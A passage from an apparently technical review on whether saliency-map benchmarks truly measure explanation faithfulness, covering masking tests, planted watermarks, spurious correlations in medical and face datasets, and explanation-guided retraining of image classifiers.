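The annotations don't establish that the classifier relied on the surroundings for those 310 photographs, because the annotators saw only what Grad-CAM highlighted. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could have spread the highlighting from a man's face onto the bicycle beside him, which would make a sound decision look unreasonable. Grad-CAM could also have highlighted the face when the classifier had used the bicycle. Using Grad-CAM to establish what the classifier used is circular, because a benchmark is supposed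 to test whether methods like Grad-CAM are accurate.

The maps seem to contain some information about the classifier, which was right for 90% of the photographs with a reasonable map and 75% of those with an unreasonable one. Reliance on shortcuts would explain this difference, but so would some photographs being harder to classify. If the person is small or turned away, the classifier is more likely to make a mistake, and a Grad-CAM map is more likely to include some of the background.

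The count also depends on the judges. The three annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.75 to 0.8 for each pair), but all had watched the same training video about biased attention. They also saw each map alongside three others from classifiers that the researchers had retrained with human masks, which may have made the original look worse. Earlier in the same study, a single annotator had rejected only 31% of the maps for another 750 photographs, compared with 55% here. The judges may account for only part of this gap, because the photographs were different and the classifier had received some further training in between.

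### Removing the foreground or the context

Behavioural checks avoid the circularity because they need no saliency map. Researchers change the image and record how the classifier's output changes.

The most direct check is to test the classifier on two versions of each image. The foreground-only version keeps the object and blanks out everything else, while the context-only version blanks out just the object. The foreground-minus-context difference is the accuracy on foreground-only images minus the accuracy on context-only images. For gender, the mask should follow the outline of the whole person, because clothing would count as context if the mask covered only the face.

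The table gives invented numbers for four gender classifiers, tested on equal numbers of men and women so that guessing gives 50%.

| Invented example | Whole image | Foreground only | Context only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 90% | 85% | 55% | +30 |
| Classifier 2 | 90% | 60% | 85% | −25 |
| Classifier 3 | 90% | 88% | 84% | +4 |
| Classifier 4 | 90% | 58% | 54% | +4 |

Classifier 1 relies mainly on the person and classifier 2 mainly on the surroundings. Classifiers 3 and 4 have the same difference in accuracy but behave differently. Classifier 3 can identify the gender from either part, so it would probably make mistakes when the two conflict. Classifier 4 cannot do so from either part alone. It may need both parts together, or the blank areas may have caused its errors. The difference is therefore informative only alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

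In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on PadChest, a large collection of chest X-rays. They looked at five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). For all five, classifiers trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. For three of the conditions, the AUC on lungs-only images was close to or below 0.5, no better than guessing.

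Some evidence outside the lungs is legitimate, because the heart lies between them and fluid can collect just beyond their outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore also removed a rectangle around both lungs, which takes out most of the chest. New classifiers trained on what remained had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, and did worse than the image classifiers on every condition. Some of the information left in the images may be about the patient or how the X-ray was taken, but these three facts do not account for all of it.

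They also gradually enlarged the blank area. For most conditions, the AUC of the original classifiers fell most sharply only once most of the X-ray was blank. This suggests that the classifiers could use features far from the lungs, in some cases near the border of the image.

The same researchers got a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Classifiers given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those given everything except the disc and 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was removed. Classifiers trained on whole images scored 0.68, so the surroundings seem to have made the task harder.

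### How masking can mislead

A classifier trained on ordinary X-rays has had no training examples of lungs surrounded by black. Its poor performance on lungs-only images could mean that it doesn't use the lungs, or that the black area disrupts its calculations. Sourget and colleagues note that this disruption may extend into the lungs, because detectors near the edge of the mask also take in some of the black area.

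Training a new classifier on the masked images avoids this problem, since its training images also have black areas. In the X-ray study, classifiers trained on lungs-only images did well on them, so the lungs contain enough evidence. But this doesn't show whether the original classifier used that evidence. Researchers need the original classifier to measure what it relies on, and the new one to check that the masked images are still usable.

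The shape of a mask can also reveal the label. Meister and colleagues' white silhouettes contained no faces or colours, but a classifier still reached an AUC of 74.8% on them, probably because the outlines showed hair length and clothing. A context-only image with a person-shaped hole contains the same outline. Covering the person with a rectangle hides the outline but still shows the person's size and position.

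Lung nodules create a further problem because only the positive images have a mask. If researchers black out the nodules and leave the negatives unchanged, a classifier trained on these images can get a perfect score by learning that a black patch means "nodule". Each negative therefore needs a patch of similar size in a similar position. Researchers can also repeat the test with a different filling, such as a blurred version of the covered area. If the result holds for both fillings, the filling is less likely to have caused it.

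### Breaking the correlation

Researchers who suspect a particular feature can test the classifier on images in which that feature no longer predicts the label. If the feature is a snowboard, the images include women with snowboards and men without them. Researchers usually divide the images into groups by label and feature, then report the average accuracy across the groups and the accuracy on the worst one, so that high accuracy on common combinations doesn't hide failures on rare ones.

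Delzer and Bender did this with Camelyon17. They chose 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy ones came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones came from the other. They trained a classifier on 800 of them, and it correctly classified 99.0% of the other 200, which had the same imbalance. They then tested it on 6,800 images in which each combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common. Accuracy fell to 55.3% overall and 9.2% for the worst combination, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the hospital.

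The researchers deliberately made this correlation unusually strong, so ordinary datasets may cause smaller drops. The drop also depended on the spurious feature. A classifier that identified blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature and the same 98% imbalance, had an average group accuracy of 72.7%. Delzer and Bender suggest that gender is harder to learn than a colour cast, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it.

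The test needs enough images of each rare combination. The Camelyon17 validation set had only two of each, so the accuracy for a rare group could be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a group has n images and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n). When p is 50%, that is about 35 percentage points for two images and 5 for a hundred.

Nobody can run this test on the pancreas dataset as it stands, because it has no healthy scans from New York and no tumour scans from the NIH. Even a few dozen scans of healthy pancreases from the New York hospital would help. A classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital would label most of them as tumours.

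### Swapping backgrounds

When the rare combinations don't exist, researchers can sometimes make them. With COCO's outlines, they can cut a woman out of a kitchen photograph, remove a man from a photograph of a ski slope, fill the gap, and paste the woman onto the slope. If the classifier changes its answer from "woman" to "man", the slope influenced it more than the person did.

Pasted images have hard edges, inconsistent lighting and people of the wrong size, any of which could cause the classifier to make mistakes. A good control is to also paste the same woman onto the background of another woman's photograph. Both pasted images have the same kinds of flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the background's effect better than a comparison with the original photograph does.

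Swapping the background works less well for scans, because a nodule can pull on the tissue around it and a pasted one would not. If a feature covers the whole image, there is no background to swap, but researchers can change the feature itself. For example, they could shift a pink Camelyon17 image towards purple and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Predicting the source of an image

If a dataset combines several collections, researchers can train a separate classifier to predict which collection an image came from, using only regions without the lesion. If this classifier succeeds, those regions contain a signature of the scanner, the hospital or the patients, but failure could mean either that there is no signature or that it is too subtle for that classifier.

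In the pancreas dataset, the choice of region matters because all the scans with cancer come from one collection and all the scans without it come from another. If the new classifier can separate the two collections using only the liver, it might have learned the scanner's characteristics, but it might also have detected signs that the cancer had spread or blocked the bile ducts. The air outside the patient's body is a better region to test because it can't show signs of disease. A classifier that can separate the collections using only a patch of air must be using something about the scanner or the image processing.

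Accuracy alone would be misleading, since always answering "New York" is right for 281 of the 361 scans, or 78%. AUC avoids this problem. A high AUC would still show only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether the original tumour classifier uses it, researchers could cover the tumour in its scans and see whether it still predicts "tumour". They would also need to test healthy scans with a similar patch, to check that the patch doesn't cause that prediction.

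### Searching for features nobody suspects

Breaking a correlation requires knowing which feature to test. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) helps find candidates by computing saliency maps for many images and grouping the maps that look alike. If a classifier uses a watermark in some images and a face in others, the maps should form two groups, which a person can then inspect.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on datasets with known spurious features, and it worked reliably only for the simplest one, the brightness of a plain background. In one set of face photographs, every picture had a watermark, usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. Ten of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy produced a group of 30 pictures, only 6 of which belonged there. When gender was the spurious feature, it produced no usable groups.

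Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers plotted the maps and drew the groups by hand. They also had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the feature could have got the same results.

Some of the failures could still be useful to an auditor. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital. In the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender were looking for other features and counted these results as distractions, but both appear to be real, unplanned associations in the data. SpRAy depends on saliency maps, so its groups are only suggestions. Researchers could test the black bar's effect by adding it to other images and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

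Counterfactual explanations can also suggest features outside the mask that the classifier may use. A generative model edits an image just enough to flip the classifier's answer. For one unsmiling face, Delzer and Bender's method changed the answer to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. The result is easy to understand, but the method needs a generative model that can produce realistic images of the subject.

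*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for spurious cues that vision-language models rely on, without using saliency maps. For each type of object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they contain each cue. The researchers ask the model under test whether the object is present, and compare its answers for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. They keep the cue for which the answers differ most.

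The table shows results for three of the five models tested on COCO, averaged over object types. A false alarm is a "yes" when the object is absent.

| Model | Objects recognised, with cue | Objects recognised, without cue | False alarms, with cue | False alarms, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

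Qwen3.5, released in 2026, did better than the two older models but still missed more than four times as many objects when the cue was absent as when it was present. Telling models which cue to watch out for didn't help much. Hosseini and colleagues also found gaps between images with and without the cue in simple classifiers that used only the output of a model's image-processing part, so the language part cannot be the only cause.

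These gaps may overstate the effect of the cues. Picking the largest of up to 32 gaps favours cues that look important by chance, although the researchers found that the gaps were larger than a random baseline. Choosing the cue with half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias. Photographs without the cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse could be partly hidden or badly lit.

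Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the object from photographs by removing the patches that contained it before the model processed the image. With the cue present, the older model Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 35.3% of the COCO photographs, compared with 13.5% for ordinary photographs that had never contained it. The researchers think the altered images make the task harder because they are so unusual. Qwen2-VL even reported objects in 5.5% of completely black images.

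SpurLens looks only for cues that an object detector can find. It discards suggested cues such as sunlight, and parts of the object itself, such as a laptop's screen. It can therefore find a snowboard next to a person, but would miss a hospital's colour cast or the size of a follicle.

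## How a spurious feature changes the benchmark's verdict

An alignment score depends on which features the classifier used and whether the saliency map shows them correctly, so a spurious feature can change which explanation method a benchmark ranks first.

### Four combinations of classifier and map

Suppose the watermark in the earlier lung-scan example is in a corner of the image, outside the radiologist's outline. The classifier uses either the nodule or the watermark, and the map is either faithful or unfaithful.

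| The classifier uses | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| The nodule | High score | Low score |
| The watermark | Low score | High score if the map highlights the nodule, low if it highlights something else |

The benchmark works as intended when the classifier uses the nodule, because only a faithful map can then score well. If the classifier uses the watermark instead, a faithful map always scores badly and an unfaithful one may score well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe both errors, so they report faithfulness tests alongside their overlap scores.

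Asking people to rate the maps doesn't solve the problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who expects to see a tumour highlighted may call a map bad even though it correctly shows that the model relied on a shortcut.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a benchmark has 100 scans with a nodule, and the classifier relies on a watermark in 80 of them and on the nodule in the other 20. The benchmark uses the pointing game, so a method gets a hit when the highest point of its map lies inside the radiologist's outline of the nodule.

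A faithful method has a 90% chance of finding the feature the classifier used, so it correctly points to the nodule in about 18 scans and to the watermark in about 72. The benchmark counts those 72 as misses. Another method finds round blobs, whatever the classifier does, and hits the nodule in 60 scans. The benchmark ranks the blob method first, by 60 hits to 18, even though only about 12 of its maps show the feature the classifier used.

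The ranking of the methods changes as the classifier relies less on the watermark. The table is based on the assumptions that the faithful method's mistakes never land on a nodule and that the blob method does equally well on all scans.

| Scans in which the classifier uses the watermark | Hits, faithful method | Hits, blob method | Scans in which the blob method shows the feature used |
|---|---|---|---|
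| 80 | 18 | 60 | 12 |
| 60 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| 40 | 54 | 60 | 36 |
| 20 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The faithful method scores higher once the classifier uses the watermark in fewer than a third of the scans. More generally, let s be the share of scans in which the classifier uses the watermark, a the faithful method's success rate and b the blob method's hit rate. The two methods tie when a(1 − s) = b, or s = 1 − b/a. The better a method is at finding nodules without the classifier's help, the less the classifier has to rely on the watermark for that method to score higher. A blob finder that hit 80 nodules, for example, would stay ahead until s fell to 11%.

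Comparisons between two faithful methods are less likely to mislead. A method that finds the right feature only 70% of the time would hit 14 nodules, so the benchmark would still rank it below the one that hits 18. But a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 4-point difference in score. With 100 scans, each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the benchmark could easily rank the two methods in the wrong order.

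### When the spurious feature is inside the mask

If the watermark covers the nodule instead of the corner, the faithful method hits the outline in 90 scans, and the benchmark ranks the two methods correctly. But the classifier still relies on the watermark in 80 scans and may fail at a hospital that doesn't use one, so the score of 90 doesn't mean the classifier is sound.

A benchmark with a larger mask misses more spurious features. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three classifiers in the same way to detect smiles, each with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. With a mask around the mouth, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the mask in 84% of the photographs for one classifier, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. With a mask that covered all the skin on the face, the figure was above 99% for all three. A nose may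 well move when someone smiles, so the third classifier isn't necessarily wrong. But a classifier that used skin colour could also score well with the larger mask.

### A possible case in brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may have found a real example when they compared scores for two types of brain tumour. Meningiomas covered 4.7% of the image on average and gliomas 3.9%, so both were about equally hard for a coarse map to locate. Yet the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour for 47% of meningiomas and only 9% of gliomas. For SVD-Fusion CAM, the figures were 75% and 24%.

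The classifier seems to have used different evidence for each tumour type. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so most of the useful evidence lies inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding brain and cause swelling, so a classifier could recognise them partly by changes outside the outline. Swelling is legitimate medical evidence, but a map that correctly showed the classifier relying on it would lose points, just as it would for a spurious feature.

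The researchers inferred this from the scores and did not test it by covering the swelling. Other results in the same comparison suggest their explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Median lift, the share of saliency inside the tumour relative to a uniform map, was also about 1.5 times as high for meningiomas with LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the predicted category, and maps from both methods barely change when the classifier's final layer has random weights, so some of the gap probably comes from how the tumours look. The gap was wider with Grad-CAM, at 2.3 times, so the researchers' explanation could still account for part of it.

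### Planting a feature that the classifier must use

Nobody knows which features a map should highlight in an ordinary image. Researchers can get around this by adding a spurious feature, training a classifier that relies on it, and checking whether the maps highlight it.

For an early experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared explanation maps from 15 methods with two reference maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. One reference marked the background. The other gave more weight to the parts of the background that the same method highlighted when the animal was absent.

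Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with the weighted reference, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal a spurious background. But that reference makes high scores easier to get, because it compares each method partly with its own output. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 with the weighted reference but only 0.075 with the plain one.

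Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a classifier trained on the same images was also highly accurate when shown only the animals. It could have used either part of the picture, so a map that highlighted a dog was not necessarily wrong.

They solved this by making the original image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and switched it otherwise. From these images alone, no classifier can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. They then chose one of the two new labels and altered part of every image that had it, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. With r = 0.5, the label is unrelated to the bird species, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration. Nearly all the saliency should then fall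 on the altered area.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers this way, and 70 were more than 95% accurate. None of the five explanation methods consistently put nearly all its saliency in the right area. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes by adding it to different combinations of the other parts. On average, it put 69% of its saliency in the right area, which covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would have put 40% there. SHAP did better with watermarks than with other alterations, and with large watermarks than with small ones. This is a problem because people need the most help with features that are hard to see.

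The experiment also covers classifiers that use both the bird and the watermark. Suppose r is 0.8, so that the bird alone allows 80% accuracy and the watermark alone allows 100%. Adding the watermark raises accuracy by 50 points if the classifier uses no other feature (from 50% to 100%) and by 20 points if it already uses the bird (from 80% to 100%). The average is 35 points out of a total gain of 50, so the watermark should get 70% of the credit. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. For a perfect classifier, the watermark's share is at least 1.5 − r. As r rose, SHAP's maps showed the expected decline in credit for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

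A classifier's reliance on a missing feature is even harder to show. Zhou and colleagues found that maps often revealed a watermark when it was present, but did worse when the classifier used its absence to predict the other label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training images of sheep, and the classifier then mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was not in the image. A classifier that predicts "no nodule" because it sees no watermark would pose the same problem.

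### Maps that highlight unused features

An explanation method must also not highlight a watermark that the classifier doesn't use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by adding a hospital tag to images. They counted a classifier as reliant if adding the tag to other images switched its prediction to the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They ran both kinds of classifier on tagged images and measured how closely each explanation map resembled one that highlighted only the tag. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods tested, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

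| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dog photographs, tag used | Dog photographs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps show the tag when the classifier uses it, but they often show it when the classifier doesn't. For dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more when the classifier ignored it than when it used it. Guided backpropagation was best at showing a tag that mattered but also had the most false alarms. All four methods performed poorly when the spurious feature was a blurred background.

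In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In the first training set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second set, half of each had it, and the third set had no watermarks. The classifier trained on the first set learned to use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

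Five explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark whichever of the three training sets the classifier was trained on. For every method, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermarked area, while the choice of training set explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all.

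Clark and colleagues conclude that saliency maps highlight eye-catching structures whether or not they are informative. They want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including a well-known 2019 case in which a map showed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Their results mean that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence by itself that a classifier relies on it, though they don't overturn the finding that classifiers use watermarks.

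However, some of the highlighting may have been faithful. The AUC of the classifier trained without watermarks fell from 90% on clean images to 87% when half the test images had a watermark. The watermark was evidently affecting the classifier's output, even though the classifier had not learned to use it to predict the category, so a map should arguably show that influence. The researchers also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the category, which could hide differences between classifiers.

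Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, also added a feature the classifier had never learned, a bright dot in the corner of test images from one category. Several methods shifted their saliency towards the dot. The design assumes that the dot doesn't change the classifier's predictions, which the researchers would need to check for each image. Their remedy, which changes the input slightly to test each explanation, reduced their error score by only 1.8% on average.

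### Experiments with better results

Explanation methods have also clearly succeeded in some tests with planted features. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits, then trained one classifier on images where the colour revealed the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both classifiers were at least 98% accurate on test images with informative colours. The plain gradient map peaked inside the square in 93.7% of images for the classifier that relied on colour, and in none for the other.

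Both classifiers received the same images, so the square's appearance cannot explain the difference. The shortcut was much stronger than the one in the cat and dog experiment, which may be why the maps separated the classifiers so well. The result also depends on the saliency method. Unlike plain gradients, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by its difference from a blank, usually black image, so bright pixels tend to get more saliency. Clark and colleagues found that storing bright pixels as low numbers greatly reduced the importance given to watermarks, which fits this explanation.

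Another experiment, in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), varied how many of the training images had a watermark. The classifier distinguished horses from zebras, and the researchers ranked 12 parts of the image by average saliency. When 25% of the images were watermarked, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. With more watermarks, the change in accuracy grew to 50%, but the rank improved only to about 1.5. The maps revealed the shortcut early but gave little indication of how much the classifier relied on it.

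*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a finer scale, strengthening a shortcut in 11 steps from 0% to 100%. It checks whether an explanation method gives less importance to the image's real contents as the classifier comes to prefer the shortcut. The blob method from the invented example would fail this test because its maps would stay the same at every step.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examined only the easier question of whether the image or the text had determined the answer of a classifier that takes both. Adding a marker to images of digits raised the image's average share of the credit from 39.6% to 74.9%. Flagging unusual shares caught every case of reliance on an image shortcut and 73.8% of those involving a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But the test groups had at most 15 inputs each, and the method requires a set of normal cases for comparison.

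### Whether people notice

A map that shows a spurious feature is useful only if someone recognises the problem. In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants looked at images, predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

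Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the faulty classifier. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they could see its wrong predictions. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can look fine when judged by its predictions, which are usually right on images that contain the shortcut.

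The 2022 study warned only some of its 200 participants about possible spurious features. Without a warning, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the medians were still 3 and 4, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifier had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV tests whether a classifier responds to a concept the user names, so someone must already suspect the spurious feature to test for it.

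*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. It evaluates explanations by comparing those from classifiers with and without the spurious feature. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain relevant information. But someone checking a single classifier has no version without the feature to compare it with, and may not notice anything odd.

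Comparing whole datasets could help with features that are hard to spot in single images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between classifiers. This would work better for a hospital tag that always appears in the same corner than for a snowboard that could be anywhere in the image.

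### The case for alignment

Supporters of alignment scores point out that saliency maps are meant for people to use. Ayyar and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone is not enough, and that a map can give users useful insights without being strictly faithful. For example, a perfectly faithful map made of thousands of scattered specks might be useless to a radiologist.

This is a good reason to measure whether people can understand and use a map, but a weaker reason to compare the map with a mask, because a map can be easy to read and still highlight a watermark. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about SmoothGrad. Its maps are easier to read than plain gradients, but nobody has established that a correct map should be smooth.

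The location of the highlighting can matter directly to users. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people reading medical images did worse when shown deliberately incorrect computer marks. If a map is meant to help a radiologist find nodules, overlap with nodules is a sensible measure. But the map is then serving as a nodule detector, and developers should evaluate it as one and not present it as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

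Another argument is that experts need to compare a classifier's reasons with their own. Lago and colleagues write mainly for clinicians and want explanations that let clinicians check a program's reasoning against their own judgement. Clinicians do need this, but the comparison works only if the map is faithful to the classifier. A benchmark that rewards agreement with experts will favour methods that hide disagreements, which are what the expert most needs to know about.

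The strongest evidence for alignment comes from using it to grade classifiers. The digit classifier that relied on colour was slightly more accurate than the other on images with informative colours, 99.6% against 98.1%. But the highest point of its map was on the digit in only 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for the other classifier. With only a mask of the digit, Bang and colleagues could have noticed the problem without suspecting the coloured square.

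The result was similar for smiling faces. In one training set, nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others had blond hair. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on test images with a similar imbalance and 66% accurate on balanced ones. The highest point of its Grad-CAM map was never on the mouth, compared with 26% of the time for a classifier trained on balanced images.

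That 26% would look alarming by itself, although this classifier was about 92% accurate on both test sets. Its maps often highlighted cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles. The biased classifier's low score was informative mainly because the researchers could compare it with the score of a sound classifier.

### Grading a classifier or grading a method

In the invented example, the faithful method's score is a(1 − s), where a is how often the method is right and s is the share of scans in which the classifier uses the watermark. A score of 18% could come from a method that is right 90% of the time and a classifier that uses the watermark in 80% of scans, or from a method that is right only 18% of the time and a classifier that always uses the nodule.

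To grade a classifier, researchers need to estimate a, the explanation method's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train classifiers that must use certain known features, then check whether the method highlights them. If the method is right 90% of the time in the dry run and then scores 18% on a new classifier, the classifier's estimated reliance on the spurious feature is s = 1 − 0.18/0.9, or 80%. This estimate works only if the method finds the unknown feature about as reliably as it found the planted one, and a dry run with watermarks is weak evidence of how well it finds blurred backgrounds.

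To grade an explanation method, researchers need a classifier for which s is close to zero. They can check that s is low by testing the classifier with the context removed and with the spurious correlation broken. A faithful map should then match the mask, if the mask includes all the legitimate evidence and little else. Even then, a blob finder that hits 95 of 100 nodules would beat a faithful method that hits 90. Researchers can identify the blob finder by running both methods on another classifier deliberately trained to use a watermark. The faithful method's score should fall sharply, while the blob finder's should stay at 95.

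Researchers also have to use the same explanation method when they compare classifiers. Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers against boxes around the objects. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which could handle 150 of the classifiers. Switching methods could therefore make a classifier look better or worse without changing the features it used. Even with the same method, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because plain gradients produce blocky maps for transformers. A ranking that mixes the two types may reflect how well the explanation method suits each one more than which classifier relies on shortcuts.

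## Training classifiers to match the masks

If a classifier relies on snowboards to recognise men, an obvious remedy is explanation-guided training, which uses the reference masks as well as the labels. In most experiments, this has brought saliency maps closer to the masks but has had less effect on which features the classifiers use.

### Two ways to use a mask

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to reduce its prediction loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The usual form of explanation-guided training adds a second term for the saliency map:

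total loss = L(f(I), y) + λ × d(E, A).

L is the prediction loss, y is the correct label, and d(E, A) is the distance between the saliency map E and the mask A. The weight λ sets how much the mask counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. At each step, training recalculates the map and adjusts the classifier to bring the map closer to the mask. This requires differentiating the map with respect to the classifier's parameters, and plain gradients and Grad-CAM are common choices because they allow this.

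The distance can compare only part of the map with the mask. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, penalise only the saliency that falls outside radiologists' boxes. A box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so forcing the map to fill the box would teach the classifier to rely on that tissue too. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) makes a similar allowance.

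The second way to use a mask is to cut the training images down to the marked region. The classifier trains on the full image I and on a copy, I_A, in which everything outside the mask is blank:

total loss = L(f(I), y) + λ × L(f(I_A), y).

This formula contains no saliency map. The snowboard is missing from the second copy, so the classifier has to recognise the man without it, but it could still use the snowboard in the full photograph. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) takes a related approach, training models to withstand changes to the regions that people marked as irrelevant.

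### Retraining the gender classifier

In *Aligning Eyes*, Gao and colleagues used the first approach on the gender classifier whose Grad-CAM maps often highlighted bicycles and other surroundings. They retrained it with masks for up to 295 photographs that it had mislabelled or whose maps an annotator had found unreasonable. They measured the distance as the average difference between the map and the mask. They could weight the two parts of the loss differently for different errors, so a photograph with the right label but an unreasonable map could count mainly towards correcting the map.

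They compared four versions of the classifier on the same 750 test photographs as before.

| Masks used for retraining | Reasonable maps | Average IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 0.23 | 82.1% |
| 119, where the label was wrong | 72.4% | 0.32 | 82.5% |
| 232, where the map was unreasonable | 79.5% | 0.34 | 81.9% |
| 295, where either was true | 81.6% | 0.36 | 82.9% |

Training the classifier to match a few hundred drawings nearly doubled the share of reasonable maps. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point (six more photographs classified correctly), which was not statistically significant.

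A reasonable map also became a weaker sign of a correct answer. Before retraining, the classifier was right for 90% of the photographs with a reasonable map. After retraining with all 295 masks, this fell to 85%, while accuracy for photographs with an unreasonable map stayed at 75%. The maps may have improved more than the decisions, or harder photographs may have moved into the reasonable group. Gao and colleagues noticed that retraining tended to shrink the highlighted area, which often removed skateboards and animals from the map but sometimes left nothing recognisable in it.

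The masks improved accuracy more when training photographs were scarce. They raised the AUC by 7.7% with one photograph per category and by 1.9% with 50. The masks evidently contain useful information that a small set of labels doesn't. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and probably had the same associations between objects and gender, so a higher AUC doesn't show that the classifier relied less on those associations.

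Gao and colleagues also tested the Attention Branch Network, a rival design with a separate branch that produces the map. Training it with 433 masks raised the average IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that people considered reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The new maps covered more of both the person and the surroundings. The judges found irrelevant content in 706 of the 750 maps, up from 576.

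### How a map can improve without the classifier

The retraining results show that the Grad-CAM maps changed, but not that the classifier stopped using snowboards. Gao and colleagues used Grad-CAM both to train the classifier and to judge the outcome, and they report no test with the surroundings removed. The nearly unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier stopped using snowboards either, because on photographs in which snowboards still tend to appear with men, a classifier that switched from snowboards to faces might be right as often as one that didn't.

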